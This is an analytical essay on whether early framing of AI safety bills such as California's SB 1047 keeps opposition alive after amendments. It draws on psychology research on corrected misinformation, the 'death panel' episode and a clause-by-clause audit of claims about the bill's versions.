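# How early public framing affects opposition to AI safety proposals after they are amended

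## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. That same week, Dean Ball, a policy researcher, published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly over the next six months, and in August he adopted many of the changes that the AI company Anthropic had requested. Ball then published his final verdict, *SB 1047 is Amended*, in the same newsletter, and in its last line he still called the bill "California's effort to strangle AI".

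The episode seems to fit a wider pattern in which critics first describe an AI safety proposal as a threat to startups, open-source software or innovation, its sponsors amend it to address the criticism, and the opposition remains unchanged. One reading is that the first description did damage that no later amendment could undo.

Ball's post is weak evidence for that reading. He said his main criticisms had hardly changed since February and supported this with examples from the amended text, such as a new state regulator that survived in all but name and a duty to take "reasonable care" that he found unclear. His more basic objection, which no amendment addressed, was that lawmakers should respond to known facts and nobody had yet shown the danger to be real. He even granted that, if it were real, the amended bill would be among the lightest-touch ways of dealing with it, a concession that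 someone fixed on a slogan would not usually make. But he also wondered whether part of his reaction came simply from having to face any compromise on a bill he had always thought flawed. The repeated phrase in his post is therefore consistent with at least two explanations of why his position did not change.

### Frame, misrepresentation, amendment, lock-in

A frame is a description of an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. "Strangle" gives the most weight to the burden on developers. A counterframe is a competing description offered in reply. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, supplied one with the phrase "light-touch, common-sense legislation". Neither phrase is true or false in the way that a statement about a clause is.

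A misrepresentation is a statement about a proposal that its text at that date contradicts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collects several. Opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, although the bill then required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. A forecast that the bill would slow open-source development is a disputed prediction, and the opinion that law should wait for proven harm is a value judgement. Some claims are borderline. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li said that the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies they have already released. The text at that point limited the duty to copies under the developer's control in one place but omitted the limit in another.

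The words "at that date" matter in this definition because a claim about the bill can be accurate when it is made and inaccurate after an amendment. When Ball wrote in February that the bill reached startups as well as large corporations, the text supported him. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and also any model of similar performance, however little computing it had taken. Wiener later removed the second part, a change that the blogger thezvi deplored in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A critic who repeated Ball's sentence after that was describing an outdated version of the bill. Corrections can also be outdated or wrong. Brookings, for example, says the bill originally defined its coverage by computing power alone, but the February text contradicts that.

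An amendment is any change to the text of a proposal or of a law already in force. A new bill with a new number is not an amendment, even if it has the same effect as one.

Lock-in is opposition that rests on a claim about a proposal and persists after someone has corrected the claim or removed the provision. A person who would have opposed the bill anyway is not locked in, even if they still believe the claim, because the claim doesn't explain their opposition.

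An experiment could measure the size of lock-in. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns similar people to three groups. The first group reads only about the amended bill, and 40% oppose it. The second reads the early claim and isn't told about the amendment, and 60% oppose the bill. The third reads the early claim and then learns that the provision it criticized has been removed, and 50% oppose the bill. The claim raised opposition by 20 percentage points, and 10 of those points remained after the correction, so the surviving share is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or one half.

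Even then, the half of the opposition that remains need not be a mistake. A first draft is evidence of what its sponsor wants, even after the sponsor deletes a clause. Ball reasoned this way from the start. In February he wrote that a bill's definitions often reveal what its authors really intended, and in August he thought SB 1047 was setting the stage for further regulation. A reader who distrusts the sponsor for such reasons has drawn an inference, perhaps a bad one, and repeating that the clause is gone will not address it.

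### How a bill changes, and who is watching

In California, a bill passes through committees and a floor vote in one house of the legislature, then through the same steps in the other. The second house typically amends it again, according to the California Budget Center. The first house must then vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. After that, the governor can sign the bill, let it become law without signing it, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, but overrides are extremely rare.

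FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions of SB 1047, five in each house. Governor Gavin Newsom received the bill on 9 September 2024 and vetoed it on 29 September. Any of the ten amendments could have made a description that was accurate in February out of date.

The Senate votes in the same record are hard to explain by first impressions alone. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 and accepted the final text in late August by 30 votes to 9. Opposition grew even though senators had first voted strongly in favour and amendments had mostly softened the bill. The February frame may have reached senators late, or companies may have lobbied harder as the bill came closer to becoming law. The vote counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

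A bill's audiences see very different amounts of it, and most voters will never read the text. They depend on news coverage and on elite cues, which are signals from a trusted politician, expert or company about which side to take. But they may not simply follow these cues. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of European survey data, found that support for legal rules was associated mainly with people's judgement of whether existing regulation was adequate, and that knowing about EU rules was not directly associated with support. These are associations in answers about regulation in general, so they don't show what voters do when a particular bill changes.

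Legislators vote on a dated version and have committee staff to explain it. Companies and investors have money at stake and pay people to read every draft. The governor decides once, on the final text, after everyone else has spoken; Newsom's office told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that he would evaluate the bill "on its merits". An amendment can succeed with one of these audiences and fail with another. For example, a company may get the wording it asked for while the public hears nothing about the change.

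### Four explanations of unchanged opposition

The first possible explanation is lock-in in the strict sense, in which the early frame, or a specific claim that came with it, continues to shape people's judgement after they know that the proposal's text has changed. This is a psychological claim, so testing it requires people who learned of the change.

Some people may still oppose an amended proposal simply because they never heard about the amendment. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported in August 2024 that AI companies had warned loudly that SB 1047 would put startup founders in jail. It also described the changes to the bill, including an exemption for anyone spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an open-source model. A voter could easily have heard the warning and missed the amendment. That seems much less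 likely for Ball, who analyzed the new version provision by provision, or for a company with a lobbyist in Sacramento.

Alternatively, the amendments may not have resolved opponents' real objections. Wiener believed that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, but Ball thought that important flaws remained. Companies also differed in whether they offered support in exchange for changes. Anthropic told legislators in July that it could support the bill with changes, whereas a Meta representative called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times. Sponsors can also amend the wrong provisions. Brookings argues that Wiener changed some provisions to accommodate opposition based on misconceptions. For example, he dropped the penalty of perjury, though prosecutors so rarely win perjury convictions that the change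 might make little difference. It did not help opponents who had read the clause correctly and objected to something else.

A similar case arose in Europe in June 2026, when the EU amended its AI Act to reduce the burden on companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the changes "more cosmetic than real". She complained of overregulation, particularly excessive demands on high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's announcement, *AI Act* (2026), described the amendments as maintaining the law's main provisions. Someone who objects to those provisions has no reason to change their mind when told that the provisions will remain.

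The last possibility is that people take sides out of self-interest or loyalty and argue about the text afterwards. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Wiener compared the dispute to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs of *West Side Story*. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier called support for the bill a "litmus test" of membership in the AI safety community. These are unmeasured impressions from people close to the dispute, but Frazier's remark suggests that loyalty can make supporters as unlikely as opponents to change their position.

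The four explanations predict different things, at least in part.

| Explanation | Among voters | Among organised opponents | When a new bill replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early frame persists | People who heard the early claim stay more hostile than people who never heard it, even when both know of the amendment | They keep making claims that the current text contradicts, and correction does not stop them | The old charge returns against a text that it does not fit |
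| The news never arrives | Opposition falls among those who learn of the amendment, but few learn of it | Little effect: they read the drafts and drop an error once someone points it out | Fresh coverage brings opinion closer to the new content |
| A substantive objection remains | Only people whose worry the amendment met change their minds | They cite provisions still in the text, say what would satisfy them, and switch if they get it | Those whose objection the new text meets come over, and the rest stay |
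| Interest or party loyalty decides | Opinion follows trusted leaders and moves when they move | Fresh objections replace the ones that amendments met; positions track costs and allies | The same camps form again, more quietly if the new bill costs them less |

Some cells are easier to check than others. Testing the voter column requires experiments or surveys that record what each person has heard. For organised opponents, researchers can compare dated letters and statements with the version of the bill that was current at the time. Self-interest and honest objection are the hardest explanations to separate, because a company that dislikes a cost will usually also have a sincere argument against it. The most revealing evidence is how the company responds when a sponsor grants what it asked for. If it then changes sides, the stated objection was probably the real one, although an amendment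 that also lowers the company's costs would fit either explanation.

A replacement bill is a less decisive test because both its content and its name change. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much weaker, and technology companies pushed back more quietly, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. A weaker bill should meet weaker resistance whether people objected to the original's content or its cost, and a new name might also free it from the earlier framing. Anthropic's reason for endorsing SB 53 does help distinguish between these explanations. It cited the bill's reliance on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and an opponent with a substantive objection should respond to such a change. Other critics repeated a familiar warning, with Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* asking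 how far lawmakers could go before the industry began to leave the state. No clause of SB 53 could contradict that prediction, so its return does not show lock-in either.

### The three cases

A law of this kind has to define which models it covers. It usually targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators rely on the amount of computation used to train a model instead. This is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and by June 2024 a "covered model" also had to cost more than $100 million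 to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

**SB 1047 and its successors, 2024 onwards.** After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the group's work as the background to Wiener's second attempt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the new bill became law in September 2025 and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, with a separate category for developers with revenues above $500 million.

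**The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028.** According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, the EU published the final version in July 2024, and the last rules take effect in August 2028. EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) that in June 2026 the Parliament and then the Council, which represents the member governments, approved the amendments that Raposo criticised.

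**Compute thresholds and reporting rules, 2023 onwards.** Ball traced the 10^26 figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The argument has since moved to Congress, where the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would scale reporting duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a different federal draft, which set the threshold at 10^25. He warned that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

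## Why a corrected or outdated claim keeps some of its influence

A claim often keeps shaping people's reasoning after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have studied it in the laboratory for decades. Lock-in is a political version of it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) says that the effect occurs even when the correction is clear and credible. Most of the experiments use invented news events or health rumours, so applying their results to bills takes some care.

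### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known version of this experiment in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. According to an early message, a closet there held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Some participants later read that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions that tested their memory, including memory of the correction, and questions that required inference, such as what might have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The researchers counted answers that relied on the closet's supposed contents, such as blaming careless storage of gas. Many participants who correctly recalled that the closet was empty still blamed the paint and gas.

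Later versions of the experiment often add a group that never reads the false claim. Researchers can then compare people who read only the claim with people who also read the correction, to see how much the correction reduced the claim's influence. They measure the remaining influence by comparing the corrected group with the group that never read the claim.

Sometimes a corrected claim has no detectable remaining influence. In an online experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, 54 people read the claim alone, 56 read the claim and a correction, and 56 read only the correction. They chose from set answers instead of writing their own. Both groups that saw the correction relied on the claim much less than the uncorrected group did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. An experiment with groups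 this size could easily miss a small remaining effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that continued influence occurs in every setting.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. One is that a retraction leaves events unexplained. The paint and gas explained the smoke and the explosions, and without them the reader has no cause for the fire. People seem to prefer a complete account that is partly false to an incomplete one. Johnson and Seifert found support for this when they gave some participants a replacement cause, evidence of arson, and those participants referred to the paint and gas much less.

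Another explanation is retrieval failure, in which memory holds both the claim and the correction, but a question about the fire brings back only the claim. If so, corrections should become less effective over time. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections that participants read without first seeing the false claim in the experiment. After a week, the corrections no longer reduced reliance on the claim.

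Familiarity could have a similar effect. *Why the “Death Panel” Myth Wouldn’t Die* (Nyhan, 2010) notes in a review of earlier work that people tend to judge a statement they have heard often as more likely to be true, and that over time they may misremember a debunked statement as true. A correction usually has to repeat the claim, but this now seems less likely to strengthen belief in it than some researchers feared. The experiments on standalone corrections found no such backfire, even after the week's delay, and *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found that the layout of a correction makes little difference.

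The remaining explanation is that people may remember the correction but distrust whoever issued it. Nyhan emphasizes a related tendency, motivated reasoning, in which people accept information that suits their views and look for faults in information that doesn't. Explaining why the false claim arose does not seem to help. Connor Desai and Reimers compared corrections that blamed deceit, corrections that blamed an honest mistake and corrections that gave no reason, and found no evidence that any worked better.

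*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pools earlier experiments and gives some support to all four explanations. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, as the gap explanation predicts. They worked worse when people had already encountered the claim several times, which fits the familiarity explanation, and when the correction came late, which fits the retrieval explanation. They also worked better when they suited the audience's worldview or came from the source of the original claim, which fits the distrust explanation. These are comparisons between different experiments, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one feature at a time.

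Most of these conditions were unfavourable for SB 1047. Critics had months to repeat the February description before the August amendments. The bill's sponsor and supporters had the strongest motive to announce the changes, but they were also the people opponents had least reason to trust.

### Accepting the correction and keeping the attitude

Most of these experiments measure what people believe or infer. A legislator counting votes cares more about whether people like the bill, and attitudes don't always follow beliefs. In three experiments, Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after it had been discredited, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls the leftover attitude a belief echo.

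Thorson's earlier dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two ways an echo can arise. In an affective echo, which is largely unconscious, the negative claim moves a person's feelings more than the correction moves them back. In a cognitive echo, the person accepts that a charge against a candidate is false but consciously reasons that other charges are now more likely to be true. Affective echoes appeared among supporters of both parties, while cognitive echoes were more common when the false claim matched what a person already thought.

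Dean Ball inferred the intentions behind SB 1047 from its first draft. His reasoning resembles the cognitive echo, but he had better grounds, because Wiener really had proposed the clauses he later deleted, whereas a false accusation is very little evidence about a candidate.

Negative claims seem particularly likely to keep influencing opinion after they are corrected. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler discredited *favourable* information about politicians and found that people then punished the politician. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports a similar asymmetry in opinions of a hospital. Among the 205 participants who saw a correction, the false claims had no leftover effect on average, because the effects of negative and positive claims nearly cancelled out. Corrected negative claims still pulled opinion in their own direction, by 0.47 points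 on general impression and 0.88 on expected quality of care, while corrected positive claims pushed opinion away from the claim, by 0.53 and 0.58 points.

Calling a bill a threat to startups is a negative claim, and negative claims are more likely to persist after they are corrected. If this difference between negative and positive claims also holds for legislation, a sponsor who oversells a bill and then has to retract the claim would do worse than one who had said nothing.

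### How large is the residue?

The usual numbers come from four meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier studies. Each reports its main result as either *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, or *r*, a correlation that runs from -1 to 1.

| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2017) | 52 effects, 6,878 people | Corrections reduced belief: *d* = 1.14 to 1.33 |
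| Walter and Murphy (2018) | 65 studies | Corrections reduced belief: *r* = 0.35 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | 32 studies, 6,527 people | A small residue survived correction: *r* = -0.05, p = 0.045 |
| Chan and Albarracín (2023) | 205 effects, 60,861 people, science topics only | No significant overall "debunking" effect: first *d* = 0.19, later revised to 0.11 |

The first two results show what corrections achieve, and they are encouraging. With a *d* of 1.14, the average person who saw a correction would believe the claim less strongly than about 87% of those who saw only the claim. Walter and Tukachinsky measured how much of the claim's influence remains after a correction and found very little. Their correlation of -0.05 accounts for 0.25% of the variation in people's answers, and its p-value of 0.045 only just passes the usual test of significance. Taken alone, this result would make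 lock-in look like a minor problem.

There is a problem with how Chan and Albarracín calculated the average in their 2023 study, which seemed to show the opposite. Its abstract concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were "on average, not successful", and other researchers cited it for that conclusion.

In the imaginary experiment from earlier, the early claim raised opposition by 20 points, and the correction removed 10 of them and left 10. Chan and Albarracín counted what a correction removed as a positive number and what it left as a negative number, then averaged the two. In this case, their method gives +10 and -10, for an average of zero. They define zero as equal amounts of correction and persistence, but a reader of the abstract could easily think it means that the correction did nothing.

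The psychologist Joe Simmons made this objection in *Meaningless Means #4*, a June 2025 post on the Data Colada blog. Simmons (2025) wrote that a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five should not average the five lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet failed. He then separated the two sets of results and found that people did correct their beliefs (*d* = 0.48) and that the misinformation did persist (*d* = -0.39). The combined figure was slightly positive mainly because the dataset held more results of the first kind. Simmons also warned readers not to cite either number, because the studies behind them were too different from one another and some might be invalid.

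Lucy Butler and colleagues made much the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis, attributing the null result to "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". Of the 52 papers they reviewed, they counted 18 that cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracín replied in October 2025, in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, that they counted six such papers and had never suggested corrections had no effect. Their main aim had been to find out what makes corrections work better or worse. They wanted as many results as possible for that, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both types of effect. They also pointed to signs of publication bias. Researchers who study correction seemed to leave failed corrections unpublished, and researchers who study persistence seemed to leave weak persistence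 unpublished. Pooling the two sets made the overall pattern look balanced.

The argument about sample size is reasonable for their purpose. The argument about bias is less convincing, since two opposite biases can cancel out on a graph while both are still present. It does give a reason to suspect that both separate figures are too large. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same main results, with some discrepancies in further checks. This confirms the arithmetic, which Simmons and Butler had not disputed.

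The two sides are not far apart on substance. Chan and Albarracín's own figure for the correction effect is *d* = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), which is well above zero but much smaller than the 2017 estimate. Butler and colleagues wrote that corrections often reduce the effect of misinformation but rarely eliminate it, and the reply quotes that sentence with approval. The finding that corrections work only in part has therefore survived the dispute, but no specific estimate of how much influence remains has. Simmons's reanalysis puts the remaining influence at about four times Walter and Tukachinsky's figure when both are in the same units, and neither is a sound estimate of how much opposition to an AI bill would outlast an amendment.

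### Death panels

The closest precedent for a claim that survived an amendment comes from American health care. In 2009, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pay for voluntary consultations about end-of-life care every five years, or more often if a patient became seriously ill. On 16 July, the commentator Betsy McCaughey said on the radio that the consultations would be compulsory and would teach old people how to "end their life sooner". Three weeks later, the former vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin wrote on Facebook that officials on a "death panel" would decide who was worthy of care, though no version of the legislation included such a panel.

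On 13 August, six days after Palin's post, Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, announced that the committee had dropped end-of-life provisions from its bill. He said this was because of the way they "could be misinterpreted and implemented incorrectly", according to The Hill's *Finance Committee drops end-of-life provision*. CBS News' *Sens. Drop End-of-Life Provision from Bill* reported that the House version still contained the consultations. Democrats later removed them from the legislation, which became law in 2010 as the Affordable Care Act.

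Belief in death panels outlasted the provision by years. Pew Research Center's *Health Care Reform Closely Followed, Much Discussed* surveyed 1,003 adults in the four days after Grassley's announcement. Of the 86% who had heard of death panels, 30% thought the claim was true and another 20% did not know. Later polls by the Kaiser Family Foundation asked whether the law let a government panel make end-of-life decisions for Medicare patients. In December 2010, 40% said it did. In March 2012, 36% said so and 20% were unsure, according to KUNC's *Study: ‘Death Panel’ Myth Persists* (2012). The figure was 41% in December 2014, according to CEPR's *What's the Approval Rating for Obamacare* (2014). HuffPost reported that a different pollster, asking a similar question, found 29% in March 2016. The Pew and Kaiser figures are not directly comparable because the wording changed, but the Kaiser results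 alone show no clear decline over four years.

This looks like lock-in, but the polls cannot establish it. Pollsters asked whether the panel existed, and a person who wrongly said yes might have rejected the news that the provision was gone or might never have heard it. The polls also don't show that the belief caused opposition. In a September 2009 poll that Nyhan analyzed, 72% of people who rejected the claim supported President Obama's plan, compared with 20% of people who believed it. But Nyhan acknowledges that people who already disliked the plan were readier to believe bad things about it, and he notes that overall support did not appear to change while the claim was most prominent. Many believers may have already opposed the plan, in which case they were not locked in by the definition used here.

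Nyhan estimated that 84% of Republicans who said they knew a good amount or more about the plan would accept the claim, compared with 73% of those who said they knew little, so ignorance does not fully explain the belief either. Among Democrats, the estimate fell from 36% to 15% as claimed knowledge rose. People rated their own knowledge, so these differences reflect confidence as much as learning, but they suggest that more news about the bill would not have affected everyone in the same way.

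In 2015 the Obama administration issued a regulation that paid doctors for the same kind of conversation. More than 80% of Americans supported the policy in a Kaiser survey that September, cited by HuffPost. Millions of people must therefore have supported paying for the consultations while believing in, or being unsure about, the panels that the consultations were said to conceal. The controversy seems to have damaged the phrase and the law more than the policy itself.

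### What happened when researchers corrected the claim

In *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel tested whether a correction could change minds. In March 2011 they recruited 948 people from an online panel, who first rated their feelings toward Palin from 0 to 100 and answered five questions about politics. Everyone then read a realistic news article, dated August 2009, about Palin's statement. For about half of them, chosen at random, the article ended with an extra paragraph saying that non-partisan experts had found Palin wrong, that the consultations were voluntary, and that no bill in Congress contained a panel to judge anyone's worth. Participants then said whether they believed the claim and whether they approved of the law.

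Among people who knew little about politics and felt neutral or warm toward Palin, the correction reduced both belief in death panels and strong disapproval of the law. It did the same among politically knowledgeable people who disliked her. But knowledgeable people who liked her very much became more likely to believe the claim and to disapprove strongly of the law.

That last result is famous but probably the least secure. Only 19% of the sample answered four or five of the questions correctly, and the average rating of Palin was 35, so few participants can have been both knowledgeable and devoted to her. The estimate for them comes from a statistical model fitted to the whole sample, at the extremes of both measures. Later research has generally found backfire to be rare. A more useful result is that opinion of the law changed along with belief in the claim. In at least some groups, then,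 the claim had been contributing to opposition and correcting it reduced that opposition, which is more encouraging for sponsors than a belief echo would be.

The extra paragraph described the House bill as it stood in August 2009, and the experiment did not inform participants that Congress later removed the consultations. The question about belief referred to Obama's "original" proposal, so participants were judging whether the claim had ever been true.

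### Claims that were true until the text changed

Death panels were never in the bill, so no amendment could have removed them. Nyhan makes the same point about false claims in general. Dropping the consultations took away the pretext for the claim, but it also eliminated a policy that many people wanted. Among the charges against SB 1047, the most similar is that developers would have to guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. The bill's text contradicted that charge from the start.

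Ball's February statement that the bill covered startups is different, because it was accurate until Wiener amended the text. The right message for a reader who still believed it in August was that the bill had changed, which didn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

None of the experiments described above tests that situation. In the warehouse study the closet had always been empty, and Thorson's participants learned that the information was wrong. *Countering False Beliefs* (2017), a review of how scientists correct the record, likewise treats a retraction mainly as a declaration that a reported finding is false. Applying the continued influence effect to amended bills therefore means extrapolating from false claims to outdated ones, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect as well as reasons to expect a stronger one.

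An outdated claim's influence might be weaker after an amendment because the amendment comes with its own explanation. Critics objected to a clause, and the sponsor removed it. This leaves no gap in the story and lets the critics accept the news without losing face. They may even welcome the change as a victory, and a critic who announces it is the source that Walter and Tukachinsky found most persuasive.

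A critic who described the original draft accurately keeps their credibility after it is amended, and corrections work less well against claims from credible sources. The old description is still true of the old draft, so searches will keep returning accurate articles about the earlier version. Readers can also still rely on what they inferred about the sponsor's intentions. If the early frame would have faded with time even without a correction, it would be harder to tell how much the correction had done.

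Researchers could test without much difficulty whether the laboratory findings on corrected claims also apply to amended bills. Three groups would read the same final bill. Two of them would first read the same early criticism, and then one would be told that the criticism had always been false, and the other that it had been true until the sponsor deleted the clause. If these two groups were equally hostile to the bill, and more hostile than the third, the laboratory findings would apply to amendments fairly well. If only the group told about the deletion remained hostile, distrust of the sponsor would be a better explanation than a failure to update. Researchers could check that explanation by asking participants what they thought the sponsor was likely to do next.

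## SB 1047: the claims made about it and the text, version by version

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text of the bill, which imposed duties mainly on developers of "covered models" (the largest and most expensive ones). Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

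Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for later violations.

Much of the public argument was about earlier versions of the bill, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists by date. The table tracks the five provisions behind the best-known criticisms. Its first column comes from the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and its June columns come from an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which prints the old and new wording together.

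| Provision | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or adopt a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than certainty | The same, with no exemption for models judged harmless | "Reasonable care" |
| Perjury | Applies | Applies | Applies | Removed |
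| Shutdown | All copies in the control of "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator | "A covered model", plus copies and modified versions the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Adds fine-tuning of a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
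| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, whose guidance developers must implement | The same | Division gains power over thresholds, but developers need only consider its guidance | No Division; an existing agency and a nine-member board |

Amendments weakened the bill in some ways and made it stricter in others. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption for models that developers judged harmless, required outside audits from 2028, and replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition. A company that became more hostile to the bill that month may have been reacting to these changes.

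Wiener announced his largest concessions on 15 August, and they match the next printed version, dated 19 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to Wikipedia, and the Senate accepted the final text the next day.

### "Developers must prove a model safe"

According to Brookings, Caltech researchers who opposed the bill said it was "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. They were right about the difficulty, but by then the bill required only "reasonable assurance".

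The criticism would have been fairer of the February text, under which a developer could escape most of the bill's duties only by certifying, before training began, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Certifying this is close to proving a negative about a model that does not exist yet. But a developer that could not do so could still train the model if it put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained. The 16 April text made even attempting the certification optional.

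The California Chamber of Commerce overlooked this in June. It argued that developers could not train a model until they had determined that it was safe, and could not determine that without training it. The Assembly committee quoted the argument with approval and removed the exemption. This ended the circular requirement, but it also meant that developers of large models could no longer use the exemption to avoid the bill's other duties.

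Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made a better version of the criticism in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm complained, accurately, that the bill explained only what "reasonable assurance" did not mean. Two weeks later Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and listed what a court should consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty and probably less rigour.

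The claim that developers had to prove safety was therefore false for the version the Caltech researchers criticized, and the August amendment moved the bill even further from requiring such proof. It is fair to ask whether "reasonable care" is clear enough for a technology with few settled safety practices, and Dean Ball still thought it was not.

### "Developers could go to jail"

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startup founders, wrote in a letter opposing the bill that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz) that this was false and irresponsible. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, so a mistaken prediction about a model would not be perjury.

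The bill did create a risk of criminal prosecution. According to its official summary, the February text expanded the crime of perjury. By the time of Wiener's letter, the bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail to prevent them. An executive who knowingly lied in it could have faced prosecution.

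Andreessen Horowitz had made a narrower claim than Y Combinator, that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". Wiener called this misleading because it suggested that startups were covered and did not mention that only people who lied were at risk. The firm's claim described the text correctly but incompletely.

In August the firm conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the certificates called for so many judgements about uncertain risks that officers would be afraid to sign them. Officers might protect themselves by listing every danger a lawyer could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. That prediction is reasonable. But the firm went too far when it added that an officer might face criminal liability for leaving out a dire consequence, however unlikely, because an officer who left something out honestly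 would not be knowingly lying.

The August amendments replaced the sworn certificates with "statements of compliance", which were subject to existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Y Combinator's claim was false throughout. The narrower claim that the bill created some criminal liability was correct only until August.

Wiener's letter was also partly inaccurate about liability. He told the firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. But the June text allowed court orders against an imminent threat, before any catastrophe. Brookings also reports that, until the August amendments, the state could sue over negligent safety practices that had not yet caused harm. Wiener's statement was a misrepresentation in the same sense as Y Combinator's, although the amendments brought the bill closer to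 his description.

### "The shutdown duty ends open-source AI"

Wiener complained that the phrase "kill switch" was misleading, but others besides the bill's opponents used it too. The law firm Benesch put it in the headline of a client alert, *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), eight days after Wiener introduced the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also described the duty as a "kill switch".

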